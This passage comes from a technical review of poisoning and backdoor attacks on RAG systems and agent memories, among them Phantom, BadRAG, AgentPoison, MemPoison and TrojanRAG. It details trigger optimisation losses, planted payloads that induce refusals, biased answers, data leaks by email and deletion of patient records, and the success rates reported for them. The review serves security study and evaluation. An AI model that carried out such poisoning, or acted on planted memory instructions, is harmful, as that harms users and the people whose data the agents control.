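The two Gemma models already refused about half of the questions with no poisoned document in the corpus, and the attack raised Gemma-7B's refusal rate by only 23 points on average, to 77%. On Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, it added more than 70 points, so it caused most of those models' refusals. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that refusal is an easy goal for an attacker because RAG systems tend not to answer when they are unsure.

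The iPhone results are direct evidence that the attack success rate includes ordinary refusals. Gemma-2B refused 93.3% of the iPhone questions, but the poisoned passage reached the top five for only 90.7%, so at least some of the refusals must have had another cause.

The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem for the larger models. Under an attack with only the retrieval part and the command, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51% to 68% of questions and GPT-4 refused 11% to 25%. Chaudhari and colleagues don't report how often these models refused without the attack, so most of GPT-4's refusals could be ones it would have made anyway.

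### Hostile opinions, threats, leaks and tool use

These results are easier to interpret because no model expressed the hostile opinion before the attack. Success rates ranged from 80% to 96% across the three triggers and four generators, but the answers differed a lot in how harmful they were. Some models invented complaints about the company or person. Gemma-7B tended to express dislike and then decline to answer, while Llama 3 8B often expressed dislike and then answered the question anyway. A user would probably find Llama's response odd but still learn what they wanted to know.

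The attack also worked outside MS MARCO. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with Vicuna-7B and triggers such as Disney and the Olympics, the success rates for refusals and hostile opinions ranged from 63% to 96%.

Insults and threats were harder to produce. With BMW as the trigger, Vicuna-7B insulted the user in 52% of cases and Llama 3 8B threatened the user in 28%. Neither did so without the optimised string. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that insults are easier to elicit than threats. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different models and only one trigger.

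Phantom also tests whether the generator can be made to leak the retrieved passages, measuring how closely its output matches them rather than reporting a success rate. The Vicuna models copied large portions of the text unchanged, while Llama 3 and Gemma copied much less. In another test, the command told Llama 3 8B to send the passages to an outside address using an email tool. The model used the tool correctly in 54.7% of cases with the bare command and 64.0% with the optimised string. This is perhaps the most worrying result for a system that holds private files, because the text can leave the system even if nobody reads the answer.

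### The test on ChatRTX

Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked ChatRTX, NVIDIA's application for running RAG on a personal computer. They kept its default settings, which pass the top four documents to the generator. They knew the generator was a compressed version of Mistral 7B but not which retriever the application used. They therefore built the passages using Contriever and hoped these would also work on ChatRTX's retriever.

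In the first test, the researchers added one file to the default collection of gaming articles, with Xbox as the trigger. The file ranked first for questions about Xbox, and the model gave the hostile responses. In the second test, they replaced the collection with about 50,000 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and used "credit", a common word in the emails, as the trigger. A question containing the word made the model output the retrieved emails, while a similar question without it got a normal answer. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA.

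The experiment shows that the attack can work on a real product, but the paper gives only example conversations, with no success rate. It is also a little surprising that the passages transferred. In the paper's tests, passages built for Contriever reached the top five on the closely related Contriever-ms only 16% of the time, and never on DPR or ANCE. A small collection has fewer competing passages, which may explain the gaming result, though this is less convincing for the collection of 50,000 emails.

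### BadRAG: a topic instead of a single word

BadRAG, another trigger attack from 2024, extends the trigger from one word to a topic. An attacker who wants to influence discussion of a political party, for example, can't rely on users typing its name, because they may mention a politician or a policy instead. The attacker therefore collects words that often appear in news and encyclopedia articles about the topic, and any of them can activate the attack. The attacker has white-box access to the retriever but knows nothing about the generator.

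The retrieval loss comes from contrastive learning, a training method that pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. Let s(x) be the dot product between the embeddings of a question x and the poisoned passage. BadRAG's attacker minimises

L = −average over q of log [ exp(s(q + t)) / ( exp(s(q + t)) + Σ exp(s(q′)) ) ]

The sum covers all the sample questions q′ without the trigger. When the triggered question scores far above any of these, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0.

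A single passage that matches many different trigger words is hard to optimise, but writing a separate passage for each word takes too many documents. BadRAG's attacker first optimises a passage for each word, then uses k-means to group the passages with similar embeddings. Zhong and colleagues had used k-means to group questions. For each group, the attacker starts from the central passage and optimises it again for all the group's trigger words.

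The revised loss replaces exp(s(q + t)) with its average over those words. Because exponentials grow quickly, one word with a very high score can outweigh several with low scores, so the loss can be low even if the passage fails on some of the words. Grouping similar words first probably limits this.

In BadRAG's tests with ten passages, merging raised the retrieval success rate from 29.6% to 98.2%. Without merging, even 200 passages reached only 71.5%.

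On Contriever, a poisoned passage ranked first for 98% to nearly 100% of triggered questions across three datasets, and for about 0.2% or less of ordinary ones. The second figure measures whether the attack stays dormant without the trigger, while Phantom's main retrieval results cover only questions that contain it. The attack was less successful on other retrievers, where a poisoned passage reached the top 10 for 30% to 82% of triggered questions on ANCE and 17% to 43% on DPR. These tests inserted trigger words at random places in existing questions, so the questions were less natural than the real queries in Phantom's tests.

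### BadRAG's payloads and results

BadRAG's attacker makes a model refuse by exploiting the model's safety training. The payload makes the retrieved text seem private, so the model declines to discuss it. With ten poisoned passages, GPT-4 refused 72% to 75% of triggered questions, Llama 2 refused 83% to 87%, and Claude 3 Opus refused 98% to nearly 100%. Without the attack, every model refused less than 0.3% of the time. A plain instruction to disregard the context made GPT-4 refuse in only 2.4% of cases.

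Claude 3 Opus was the most vulnerable model in this test, which BadRAG attributes to its stronger safety training. This explanation is reasonable because the attack relies on the model's caution about private data. But the test compared only three models, which differ in many other ways, so it can't establish the cause.

BadRAG describes ten passages as 0.04% of the corpus. That matches one of its three question datasets, which has 23,215 passages, but not Natural Questions or MS MARCO, which have millions. Either the experiments used much smaller samples of those two corpora, which would make retrieval easier, or the percentage is wrong for them.

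BadRAG is also meant to change how a model talks about a topic. The payload comes from real articles that are factual but one-sided, because generators tended to disregard invented attacks on the topic. ChatGPT wrote 300 open-ended questions for each topic and rated the sentiment of the answers. The table shows the share of answers rated negative, first with the clean corpus and then with the poisoned one.

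| Topic | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.5% / 67.2% | 0.2% / 72.0% | 0.0% / 52.5% |
| TikTok | 4.3% / 83.9% | 3.0% / 79.2% | 3.3% / 76.1% |
| Chinese people | 0.2% / 36.9% | 0.0% / 29.7% | 0.0% / 17.2% |

These effects are large, and the rated quality of the answers barely changed, so users would have little reason to suspect anything. The lower rates for the last topic may reflect more safety training on questions about race. One limitation is that any rating below zero counted as negative, so a mildly critical answer counted the same as a hostile one. The attack consists of getting critical articles retrieved, since a generator that works correctly will naturally write a critical summary when most of the articles it receives are critical.

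### How the two losses differ

Both losses reward a passage for scoring higher on triggered questions than on ordinary ones, but they treat uneven results differently. Suppose that adding the trigger raises one passage's score by 8 on the first question and 0 on the second, and raises another passage's score by 4 on both. Phantom's loss uses only the average increase, so it is −4 for each passage. For simplicity, suppose BadRAG's loss also compares each triggered question only with its plain version. It is then about 0.35 for the uneven passage and 0.02 for the even one, so it strongly favours the passage that works on both questions.

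BadRAG's loss changes very little when the gap between a passage's similarity to triggered questions and its similarity to ordinary ones is already large and widens further, so the search gains more from improving questions on which the attack still fails. The full version of the loss also compares every triggered question with all the ordinary questions in the sample, which penalises a passage that matches even one ordinary question very well. In Phantom's loss, a large gain on other questions can offset such a match.

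In principle, BadRAG's loss seems better suited than Phantom's to an attack that must work reliably but stay dormant without its trigger. However, adding the same amount to every score leaves both losses unchanged, so neither ensures that the passage outranks the legitimate ones. The published success rates don't show which loss works better in practice, because the two attacks used different triggers, numbers of passages and ways of building the test questions.

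### Which words make workable triggers

A famous name is not automatically a good trigger. The attacker can't change the retriever, so the word must already have a strong and consistent effect on the embeddings of questions that contain it. Chaudhari and colleagues express this as a geometric condition. If every question had the same threshold for the top-k, a perfect trigger would require a direction v and a threshold c such that

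E(q) · v > c for every question with the trigger, and E(q) · v < c for every question without it

In other words, a flat boundary must separate the two sets of questions. This is not enough, because the attacker also has to find real text with an embedding close to v.

They tested the idea on 198 words from MS MARCO queries, using 50 questions with each word and 50 without. A flat boundary separated the two sets almost perfectly for nearly every word, so separability alone couldn't distinguish good triggers from bad ones. The distance between the two sets' average embeddings predicted success reasonably well, especially when it was very large or very small. This fits the simplified loss above, since a larger average shift Δ lets the attacker reach a lower loss.

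The experiment also suggests that many words don't work as triggers. Chaudhari and colleagues called a trigger viable if the attack succeeded more than once. They chose this cutoff because it split the words roughly in half, so about half succeeded at most once. An attacker would probably have less success with an arbitrary word than the main tests showed for brands and celebrities. But an attacker can estimate a word's chances before planting anything, using only the retriever's question encoder and some sample questions.

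### What later tests found

Phantom's attacker builds the part of the passage meant for the retriever before adding the string meant for the generator. Adding that string changes the passage's embedding and can undo some of the optimisation for retrieval. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-GCG*, report that this sometimes caused retrieval to fail. Their method optimises for the retriever and generator together, and its success rate was on average 5% higher than those of earlier attacks.

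An independent test found much lower success rates than the original paper reported. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, planted five Phantom passages with "iPhone" as the trigger and a command to refuse to answer. With DPR as the retriever and Llama 2 as the generator, the attack succeeded on 24% of questions from Natural Questions, 60% from HotpotQA and 38.5% from MS MARCO.

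The choice of retriever probably explains part of the drop in Kim and colleagues' results. In the original paper, the retrieval success rate on DPR was only 38% to 71%, even with a 256-token retrieval part. Kim and colleagues also added the trigger to existing questions unrelated to iPhones, and such questions may not behave like real ones.

Phantom's passages are also easy to detect, because HotFlip's gibberish has high perplexity, meaning its words are very hard for a language model to predict. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter easily separated such text from normal documents in tests on the Quora dataset. In Kim and colleagues' tests on three datasets, a perplexity filter removed every Phantom passage that the retriever returned.

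More fluent text is harder to filter but seems to make a weaker attack. Kim and colleagues used the same trigger and command to test a method that selects words for naturalness as well as similarity. The perplexity filter missed 38% to 79% of its passages, but even without any defence the attack succeeded on only 9.5% to 20.5% of questions.

BadRAG may avoid this trade-off because its passages put a short piece of optimised text before a much longer piece of normal prose, which lowers the average perplexity of the whole passage. The BadRAG paper found that GPT-2, an older language model, could not reliably distinguish these passages from clean ones by fluency. Kim and colleagues did not test BadRAG, so their results for Phantom don't show whether a filter that examines individual words would catch BadRAG's passages.

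## AgentPoison: a trigger that moves queries into one region of the embedding space

The attackers in Phantom and BadRAG use natural words as triggers, and many words change a question's embedding too little to be useful. The attacker in *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limit by searching for a short string of tokens that moves almost any query into one small region of the embedding space, far from the ordinary contents of the memory. The planted entries contain the same string, so they lie in that region too and the retriever returns them.

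### Agents that copy retrieved examples

AgentPoison targets agents, systems in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a database. Many agents keep a memory of past tasks, in which each entry pairs an earlier query (the key) with the solution the agent used (the value). When a new query arrives, the agent retrieves the entries whose keys have the highest cosine similarity to it and puts them in the prompt as worked examples, which the generator tends to imitate.

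These agents usually embed queries and keys with the same encoder. If the attacker plants a key made of an ordinary query plus the trigger, its embedding will be close to that of a user's query containing the trigger. The attacker can therefore put all the optimisation into the trigger and doesn't need a long gibberish passage like Phantom's.

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a few entries to the agent's memory and has white-box access to the retriever. The attacker wants the agent to take a chosen harmful action whenever the query contains the trigger, and otherwise to behave as before.

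The attacker can plant two kinds of values. The more obvious kind replaces a correct solution with the harmful one. For the other kind, the attacker takes genuine cases in which the target action was correct and adds only the trigger to the query. For a driving agent, these would be cases where the car needed to stop. The agent may then associate the trigger with stopping, although anyone who audits the entries will find only sensible decisions.

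### Four losses

Let Q be a sample of ordinary queries and q + t a query with the trigger t inserted. The attacker runs k-means on the keys of the benign entries to get N centres, c₁ to c_N. Zhong and colleagues used k-means to find groups of questions to attack, but here the centres mark the areas to avoid. The first two losses are uniqueness and compactness:

L_uni = −(1/(N·|Q|)) · Σ ‖E(q + t) − c_n‖, summed over every q in Q and every centre c_n

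L_cpt = (1/|Q|) · Σ ‖E(q + t) − m‖, summed over every q in Q, where m is the average of E(q + t)

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The uniqueness loss, L_uni, is low when the triggered queries are far from the benign centres. The compactness loss, L_cpt, is low when the triggered queries are close to one another. The attacker minimises L_uni + λ · L_cpt, where λ sets the weight of the compactness loss.

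Suppose the benign entries have two centres, at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the attacker tries three triggers on two sample queries with λ = 1.

| Trigger | Embeddings of the two triggered queries | L_uni | L_cpt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both at (0, 4) | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| B | (0, 4) and (0, −4) | −5 | 4 | −1 |
| C | both at (0, 0) | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Trigger A works best for the attacker. A single planted entry near (0, 4) would match both queries, with no benign entries nearby to compete. Trigger B also moves the queries away from the benign entries, but in opposite directions, so the attacker would need an entry in each place. Trigger C keeps the queries together but leaves them between the two benign groups, where benign entries could outrank the planted one and ordinary queries could retrieve the planted one.

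The other two losses act as constraints. The target-action loss is the negative of the average probability that the generator takes the harmful action, given the triggered query and the retrieved entries. An attacker who can't read these probabilities can estimate them by running the generator on sample queries and counting how often it takes the action. Chen and colleagues list a threshold of 0.8 for this loss, which presumably means a probability of at least 0.8, because the loss as written is never above zero. The coherence loss measures how hard the triggered query is for GPT-2 to predict, and constraining it helps the trigger fit in with the text around it.

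### The beam search

A beam search keeps several candidates at each step and extends the best of them. AgentPoison's version works as follows:

1. A language model writes b short strings relevant to the agent's task, which serve as the first triggers.
2. For each trigger, the attacker picks one token at random and uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to shortlist 500 replacements that should lower L_uni + λ · L_cpt.
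3. The attacker samples 100 of these, favouring coherent ones, and discards any that neither meet the target-action threshold nor match the previous step's target-action loss.
4. The attacker keeps the b best triggers that improve the combined loss, then repeats from step 2 until the search converges.

Step 3 needs the looser test because hardly any candidates meet the threshold early on. Chen and colleagues report b = 1 in the conference version, so the search in their experiments kept only one trigger at a time.

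### Tests on three agents

The driving agent plans a car's movements. The target action the attacker wants is sudden braking, and the final effect is a planned path that deviates too far from the correct one over the next three seconds. The question-answering agent searches Wikipedia passages to answer questions that take several steps of reasoning. Its target action is to mention the trigger in its reasoning, and the final effect is a wrong or unhelpful answer. The health-records agent writes code to query a hospital database. Its target action is to decide to delete a patient's data, and the final effect is a delete command.

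Chen and colleagues tested each agent in four set-ups, each pairing GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 with one of two types of retriever. The triggers had six tokens for the driving agent, five for the question-answering agent and two for the health-records agent. The table averages the results over the four set-ups.

| Agent | Entries planted / memory size | Retrieval | Target action | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
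| Driving | 20 / 23,000 | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 4 / 10,000 | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% |
| Health records | 2 / 700 | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% |

AgentPoison counts retrieval as successful only if every retrieved entry is poisoned, which is stricter than the usual requirement of at least one poisoned passage in the top-k. The target-action rate covers only cases where retrieval succeeded. Across all three agents, success rates averaged about 81% for retrieval, 59% for the target action and 63% for the final effect.

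The AgentPoison abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80% on each agent, with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. But only the retrieval rate averages more than 80%, and it falls to 64% on the question-answering agent. The poisoned share was 0.09% for the driving agent and 0.04% for the question-answering agent, but 0.29% (2 of 700 entries) for the health-records agent. The health-records agent's memory originally had only four entries, and Chen and colleagues enlarged it because nearly every attack they compared succeeded on such a small memory.

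Chen and colleagues also report that accuracy on ordinary queries fell by an average of 0.74 points, but their results match this figure only if every increase in accuracy counts as zero. A plain average gives a drop of 0.03 points, with changes ranging from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.3. Either way, the attack had little effect on ordinary queries overall. When they adapted Zhong's method to the same agents, retrieval averaged 58% and accuracy fell by about 6 points.

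### The final effect also needs a baseline

The three success rates don't measure steps that each cause the next. If the final effect always required successful retrieval followed by the target action, it would have occurred in about 49% of cases, not 63%. A few poisoned examples among benign ones may sometimes be enough to cause harm, but agents also fail without any attack.

This is clearest for the question-answering agent, because any wrong or unhelpful answer counts as the final effect. Without an attack, the agent got 33% to 53% of questions wrong, depending on the set-up. AgentPoison raised this by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. In one set-up, Chen and colleagues also tested BadChain, an older attack with a trigger that isn't optimised for retrieval. Its entries were successfully retrieved for 1.2% of queries and never produced the target action, yet its final-effect rate was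 45.1%, below the agent's 49% error rate without any attack.

The health-records results are harder to explain. With Llama 3 and one of the retrievers, the agent decided to delete data in only 7.7% of cases with successful retrieval, but the reported final effect was 68.9%. The agent is unlikely to issue delete commands by accident that often, so it may have issued them without first stating the decision, or the measure may have counted other failures. The target-action rates of 92% to 98% with GPT-3.5 are better evidence that the attack can work on this agent.

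### What each loss contributes

Chen and colleagues removed one loss at a time, using GPT-3.5 and one type of retriever. Each cell shows the retrieval rate, then the accuracy on ordinary queries.

| Version | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 80.0% / 91.1% | 65.5% / 65.7% | 98.9% / 72.9% |
| No uniqueness | 57.4% / 87.8% | 25.5% / 57.1% | 65.6% / 65.6% |
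| No compactness | 63.0% / 90.1% | 38.6% / 62.8% | 82.0% / 72.5% |
| No target action | 81.3% / 91.3% | 57.1% / 62.0% | 90.2% / 75.4% |
| No coherence | 83.5% / 91.5% | 67.7% / 67.1% | 95.4% / 77.0% |

Uniqueness matters most for retrieval, followed by compactness. Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends more on compactness, but on all three agents accuracy fell further without uniqueness than without compactness. This fits the geometry, since planted entries close to benign ones are more likely to be retrieved for ordinary queries.

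Removing the target-action loss lowered the rate of the target action by only about 7 points on the driving agent and by less than 2 on the others. Once all the retrieved examples are poisoned, the generator seems to copy them largely regardless of how the trigger is worded.

### One entry, one token and other retrievers

The retrieval rate averaged 62.0% with a four-token trigger and one planted entry, and was 79.0% with a one-token trigger and 32 planted entries. These tests varied trigger length and the number of entries separately, although the paper's introduction describes the attack as effective with one entry and one token together. A single entry can meet the strict definition of retrieval success only if the agent retrieves a single example, so the 62.0% figure may not apply to agents that retrieve several.

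Chen and colleagues tried each trigger on five open retrievers and an OpenAI embedding model available only through an API. The triggers generally transferred well, especially between retrievers with similar training, whereas Zhong's passages almost never transferred. Chen and colleagues suggest that a region that is unusual for one retriever is likely to be unusual for others trained on similar data. The triggers may also transfer for the simpler reason that the query and the planted key share the same odd words, which any reasonable retriever should treat as a similarity.

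Small changes to the trigger can weaken the attack. On the driving agent, inserting three random letters into the trigger lowered the retrieval rate from 80.0% to 46.9%, and rephrasing the trigger lowered it to 66.0%. A defender can weaken the attack more by rephrasing the whole query, at least on the health-records agent, where the final effect fell from 58.3% to 17.0%.

### Who puts the trigger in the query?

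AgentPoison's main weakness is that users are very unlikely to type its optimised triggers. The driving agent's trigger reads like a slightly garbled safety reminder, and the other two are short runs of unrelated words. Chen and colleagues explain how an attacker might get entries into the memory, for example by editing Wikipedia, but their description of the attacker doesn't cover how the trigger gets into the query.

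Later researchers have criticised both assumptions. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers often can't write to the memory or change other users' queries. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) also treats direct memory access as a stronger assumption than its own attack makes. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) exclude attackers who can edit the memory or write as the user, because such attackers already have privileged access.

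Dong and colleagues' own attack, MINJA, avoids the problem by using a term the victim already types, such as a patient number. The attacker, an ordinary user who shares a memory with the victim, asks questions about that term and adds text that leads the agent to use another patient's data. The agent stores its faulty reasoning as a past example. Over several queries, the attacker gradually removes the added text until the stored question looks normal.

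In tests with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, MINJA got its entries into memory 98.2% of the time and succeeded on 76.8% of the victim's queries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises these tests for using idealised conditions, including very little existing memory. MINJA also has a narrower reach than AgentPoison, since each attack covers only the queries that mention one victim's term.

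Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, suggest more realistic routes for an artificial trigger:

- **Through a document.** The attacker hides the trigger in a web page, email or shared file. When the user asks the agent to summarise it, the trigger enters the conversation without the user typing anything.
- **Through the victim's habits.** The attacker designs the trigger around words that a particular person is likely to use.
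- **Through the attacker's own query.** The attacker types the trigger.

The document route seems the most practical, but an attacker who can get text in front of the agent could put the harmful instruction there directly, without poisoning the memory first. The trigger's main advantage is probably that it looks harmless, so a filter that scans the document for instructions may find nothing. If the attacker types the trigger, the attack harms other people only when the agent controls something they share, such as a hospital database. The habit route makes the attack more like Phantom, and the attacker may again have to use words with a weaker effect on the embedding.

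### MemPoison: triggers that survive rewriting

AgentPoison also assumes that the memory stores entries word for word. Many newer agents use a language model to pick out the important facts from a conversation and rewrite them before storing them. This can break a trigger attack because the model may drop the trigger as noise, store it separately from the payload, or change its wording.

MemPoison, which Wang and colleagues presented at a security conference in November 2026, is designed to survive this process. (A July 2026 paper by Gao, Xia and colleagues, also titled *MemPoison*, is unrelated.) The attacker plants the poison in conversation or in documents the agent reads. A linking sentence makes the payload depend on the trigger, so the memory system is more likely to keep them together. The attacker also makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because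 language models tend to leave names unchanged when they rewrite text.

The search first uses gradients from a model that recognises names to shortlist tokens, then chooses among them with two losses much like AgentPoison's. The compactness loss uses squared distances. The replacement for uniqueness, with a safety margin δ, is

L_iso = average of max(0, δ − ‖E(x) − c_n‖) over every text x with the trigger and every benign centre c_n

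The difference matters when the benign groups are unevenly spaced. Suppose three centres lie on a line at 0, 1 and 10. Queries that a trigger moves to 10 are on average 6.3 from the centres, while queries moved to 5 are on average 4.7 away. Minimising AgentPoison's uniqueness loss therefore selects 10 over 5, even though one of the benign groups is centred at 10. With a margin of 3, L_iso is 1 at position 10 and 0 at 5, so minimising it selects 5, which is in the empty space between groups.

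Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent, each with 2,000 benign memory entries and one planted entry. They compared plain storage with A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, three systems that rewrite their input. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three agents. The middle column shows results for MemPoison's own trigger without the linking sentence.

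| Memory | AgentPoison, adapted | MemPoison without the link | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | 43–72% | 48–91% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 10–18% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 0% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 0% | 91–95% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AgentPoison, which was not designed for planting through conversation. The middle column is more informative because it shows that even a trigger optimised for these conditions fails on LangMem and Mem0 if nothing links it to the payload. MINJA also did much worse than in its original tests, succeeding on 6% to 45% of queries with plain storage and 1% to 26% with rewriting. This supports the criticism that the original tests were too favourable.

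Rewriting by memory systems also limits the length of the trigger. Longer triggers generally improved retrieval in AgentPoison's tests, but MemPoison worked best with triggers of three tokens. Memory systems were more likely to shorten or paraphrase longer triggers, so the stored version no longer matched the query.

### Who decides what to remember

When Mem0 handled storage, MemPoison succeeded on 82% to 95% of queries across seven models, including 85% on GPT-5.4 and 88% on Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues then tested Hermes Agent, an open-source agent in which the main model also decides what to store.

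| Model in Hermes Agent | Poison stored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.6 usually declined to store the poison, but when Mem0 had already stored it, the model acted on it most of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to safety training that works better when a model decides what to remember than when it uses an existing memory. This explanation fits the results, but the Hermes test used a harmful medical recommendation presented as the user's own preference. A less suspicious payload might succeed more often. The researchers typed the trigger themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real user's query would contain it.

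### MemoryDojo: poisoned memory without a trigger

An attacker can avoid the trigger problem by planting an instruction that applies to any relevant task. *MEMORYDOJO* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how far such an instruction spreads, using 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacker's only action is to add text to one tool result, such as an email that the agent reads. The benchmark tracks whether the memory system stores the text, whether later tasks retrieve it and whether the agent acts on it.

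The table shows the share of later tasks in which an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna did what the attacker wanted. In the second column, another language model had improved the payload for each memory system through trial and error. In the third column, the agent's memory already held about 50 conversations, and the tasks came from all four areas.

| Memory system | Basic payload | Optimised payload | After a long benign history |
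|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Most of the variation in the first column arises after storage. Four of the five systems stored some form of the basic payload at least 97% of the time, and Mem0 did so 61% of the time. But Graphiti retrieved it for only 33% of later tasks, compared with 90% for A-Mem. Even after retrieving it, agents acted on it in at most about a quarter of cases.

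Yang and colleagues also found that the poison can spread within an agent's memory. An agent that follows the planted instruction may record what it did, creating new entries that make the instruction look like established practice, so deleting only the original entry might not end the attack.

The attack can be harmful even at the low rates in the last column, since a single unauthorised payment could be enough. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of the sequences. But the low rates suggest why an attacker might still want a trigger. After the long history, the five systems retrieved the poison for only 5% to 44% of later tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a single MemPoison entry ranked first for more than 95% of triggered queries, even with 7,000 benign entries in the memory. The two experiments used different tasks and agents, so the results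 aren't directly comparable, but an optimised trigger probably helps most when the memory is full of other material.

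## TrojanRAG and later attacks: triggers trained into a model or placed in the prompt

In Phantom, BadRAG and AgentPoison, the attacker can't modify the retriever. An attacker who can retrain the retriever can make it respond to almost any trigger, including a phrase people already use. This backdoor remains until the victim replaces the model, even if they delete suspicious documents.

Other attackers put the trigger in a prompt that people copy or buy, without changing the weights. People who use the prompt then include the artificial trigger in their queries, whereas AgentPoison had no way to get its trigger there.

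### TrojanRAG: training the retriever to recognise a trigger

*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who publishes a retriever and its knowledge base together as a tool for keeping a language model up to date. The victim downloads both and connects them to a generator, which the attacker never needs to access.

The attacker first chooses a target answer for each kind of question. In the main tests, the target was the same name for every "who" question with the trigger and the same country for every "where" question with it. A language model then writes five passages for each sampled question that make the target answer seem correct. It also condenses each question and its passages into a short statement of subject, relation and object, which gives the retriever more text to match.

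Next comes fine-tuning with contrastive learning. For a question q, a matching passage p and a set of irrelevant passages n, the attacker minimises

L = −average of log [ exp(s(q, p)/α) / Σ exp(s(q, n)/α) ]

Here s is the similarity score, and α is a constant that controls how strongly differences in score affect the loss. The passage p is a correct one for an ordinary question and a planted one for a question with the trigger. Training on both kinds of question preserves normal retrieval while tying the trigger to the planted passages. The published formula sums only over the irrelevant passages, while the standard version also includes p. Cheng and colleagues followed DPR's training settings, so they probably used the standard version.

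BadRAG's loss has nearly the same form, but BadRAG's attacker changes the words of a passage and keeps the encoder fixed, while TrojanRAG's attacker trains the encoder and keeps the passages fixed. Suppose α is 1 and a triggered question scores 2 with a planted passage and 5 with its only competitor. If the sum includes p, the loss is about 3.05. If training changes the scores to 6 and 3, the loss falls to about 0.05. The same training must keep the competitor ahead for the question without the trigger, so the encoder has to give the trigger much more weight than before.

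An attacker can train several backdoors into one retriever. In Cheng and colleagues' plots, questions with different triggers form separate clusters, away from the ordinary questions. They also offer a proof that the backdoors do not interfere with one another, but it assumes that each training loss is convex (has a single valley), which is not true of neural networks.

### What TrojanRAG's tests measured

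Cheng and colleagues tested two ways for the trigger to enter a question. In one, the attacker types a short, meaningless string that also appears in the planted passages. In the other, the trigger is a common way of opening a question, so an ordinary user can set off the attack by accident.

The tests used DPR to retrieve five passages, and used four open generators with about 7 billion parameters each, all from 2024 or earlier, to produce the outputs. The table shows the share of outputs that contained the attacker's answer, as a range across the four generators. The SST-2 task is to judge whether a film review is positive, and the AG News task is to sort news by topic.

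| Dataset | Clean system | Attacker's string | Everyday phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.5–57.0% | 76.5–90.0% | 83.5–89.0% |
| HotpotQA | 1.2–6.3% | 74.2–78.1% | 60.9–66.8% |
| MS MARCO | 3.3–9.0% | 63.7–84.3% | 71.0–85.3% |
| SST-2 | 0.3–44.7% | 91.3–99.7% | 93.7–100% |
| AG News | 1.0–17.5% | 76.6–87.6% | 56.0–92.8% |

The everyday phrase worked about as well as the artificial string on most datasets. This is the most important result here because it means nobody has to insert an odd trigger. But a common phrase would set off the attack often, so users would probably notice it sooner.

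Two of the baselines are surprisingly high. With a clean system, ChatGLM gave the attacker's answer to 57% of the Natural Questions items, so the attack added only 26.5 points. The other three generators had baselines of 5% or lower on that dataset. On SST-2, Gemma gave the attacker's answer for 44.7% of the items with a clean system.

Planting several passages per question also helps the attacker. Cheng and colleagues planted five for each poisoned question and retrieved five, as in the main PoisonedRAG tests, so the generator may have seen few other passages. Training the retriever doesn't reduce the number of documents the attacker has to write.

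Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by about four points or less in 45 of 48 comparisons. The largest drop was 11.3 points, for ChatGLM on SST-2. Someone who tested the retriever before installing it would probably see nothing unusual.

Cheng and colleagues also used TrojanRAG to make generators produce insulting stereotypes and comply with harmful requests. GPT-4 judged 29% to 92% of the answers to harmful requests harmful when the attacker supplied the trigger, compared with less than 10% when the researchers made the requests directly. But the corpus for the harmful-request test held 2.5 million planted passages and fewer than 1 million clean ones, and half of the passages in the stereotype test were planted. Both tests therefore measure a much easier attack than hiding a few documents among millions.

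TrojanRAG had lower success rates in a later comparison. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) report in *AIP* that it succeeded on none of their medical questions, 67% of their questions about Amazon products and 38% of those about films. However, they describe their baselines as black-box attacks based on prompts, whereas TrojanRAG trains the retriever, so their version may have differed from the original.

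### BiasRAG: a social group as the trigger

TrojanRAG ties a particular phrase to a particular answer. BiasRAG, introduced in *Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), ties a social group to a stereotype. Questions about the group activate the attack, so the attacker doesn't need to add unusual words.

The attack has two phases. Before the victim installs the retriever, the attacker trains its query encoder to place the target group close to the chosen bias in the embedding space. Once the system is running, the attacker plants documents that express the bias, and the altered encoder makes them more likely to reach the generator. Deleting the documents does not stop the encoder from favouring biased material, and they may remain in the corpus after a developer retrains the encoder.

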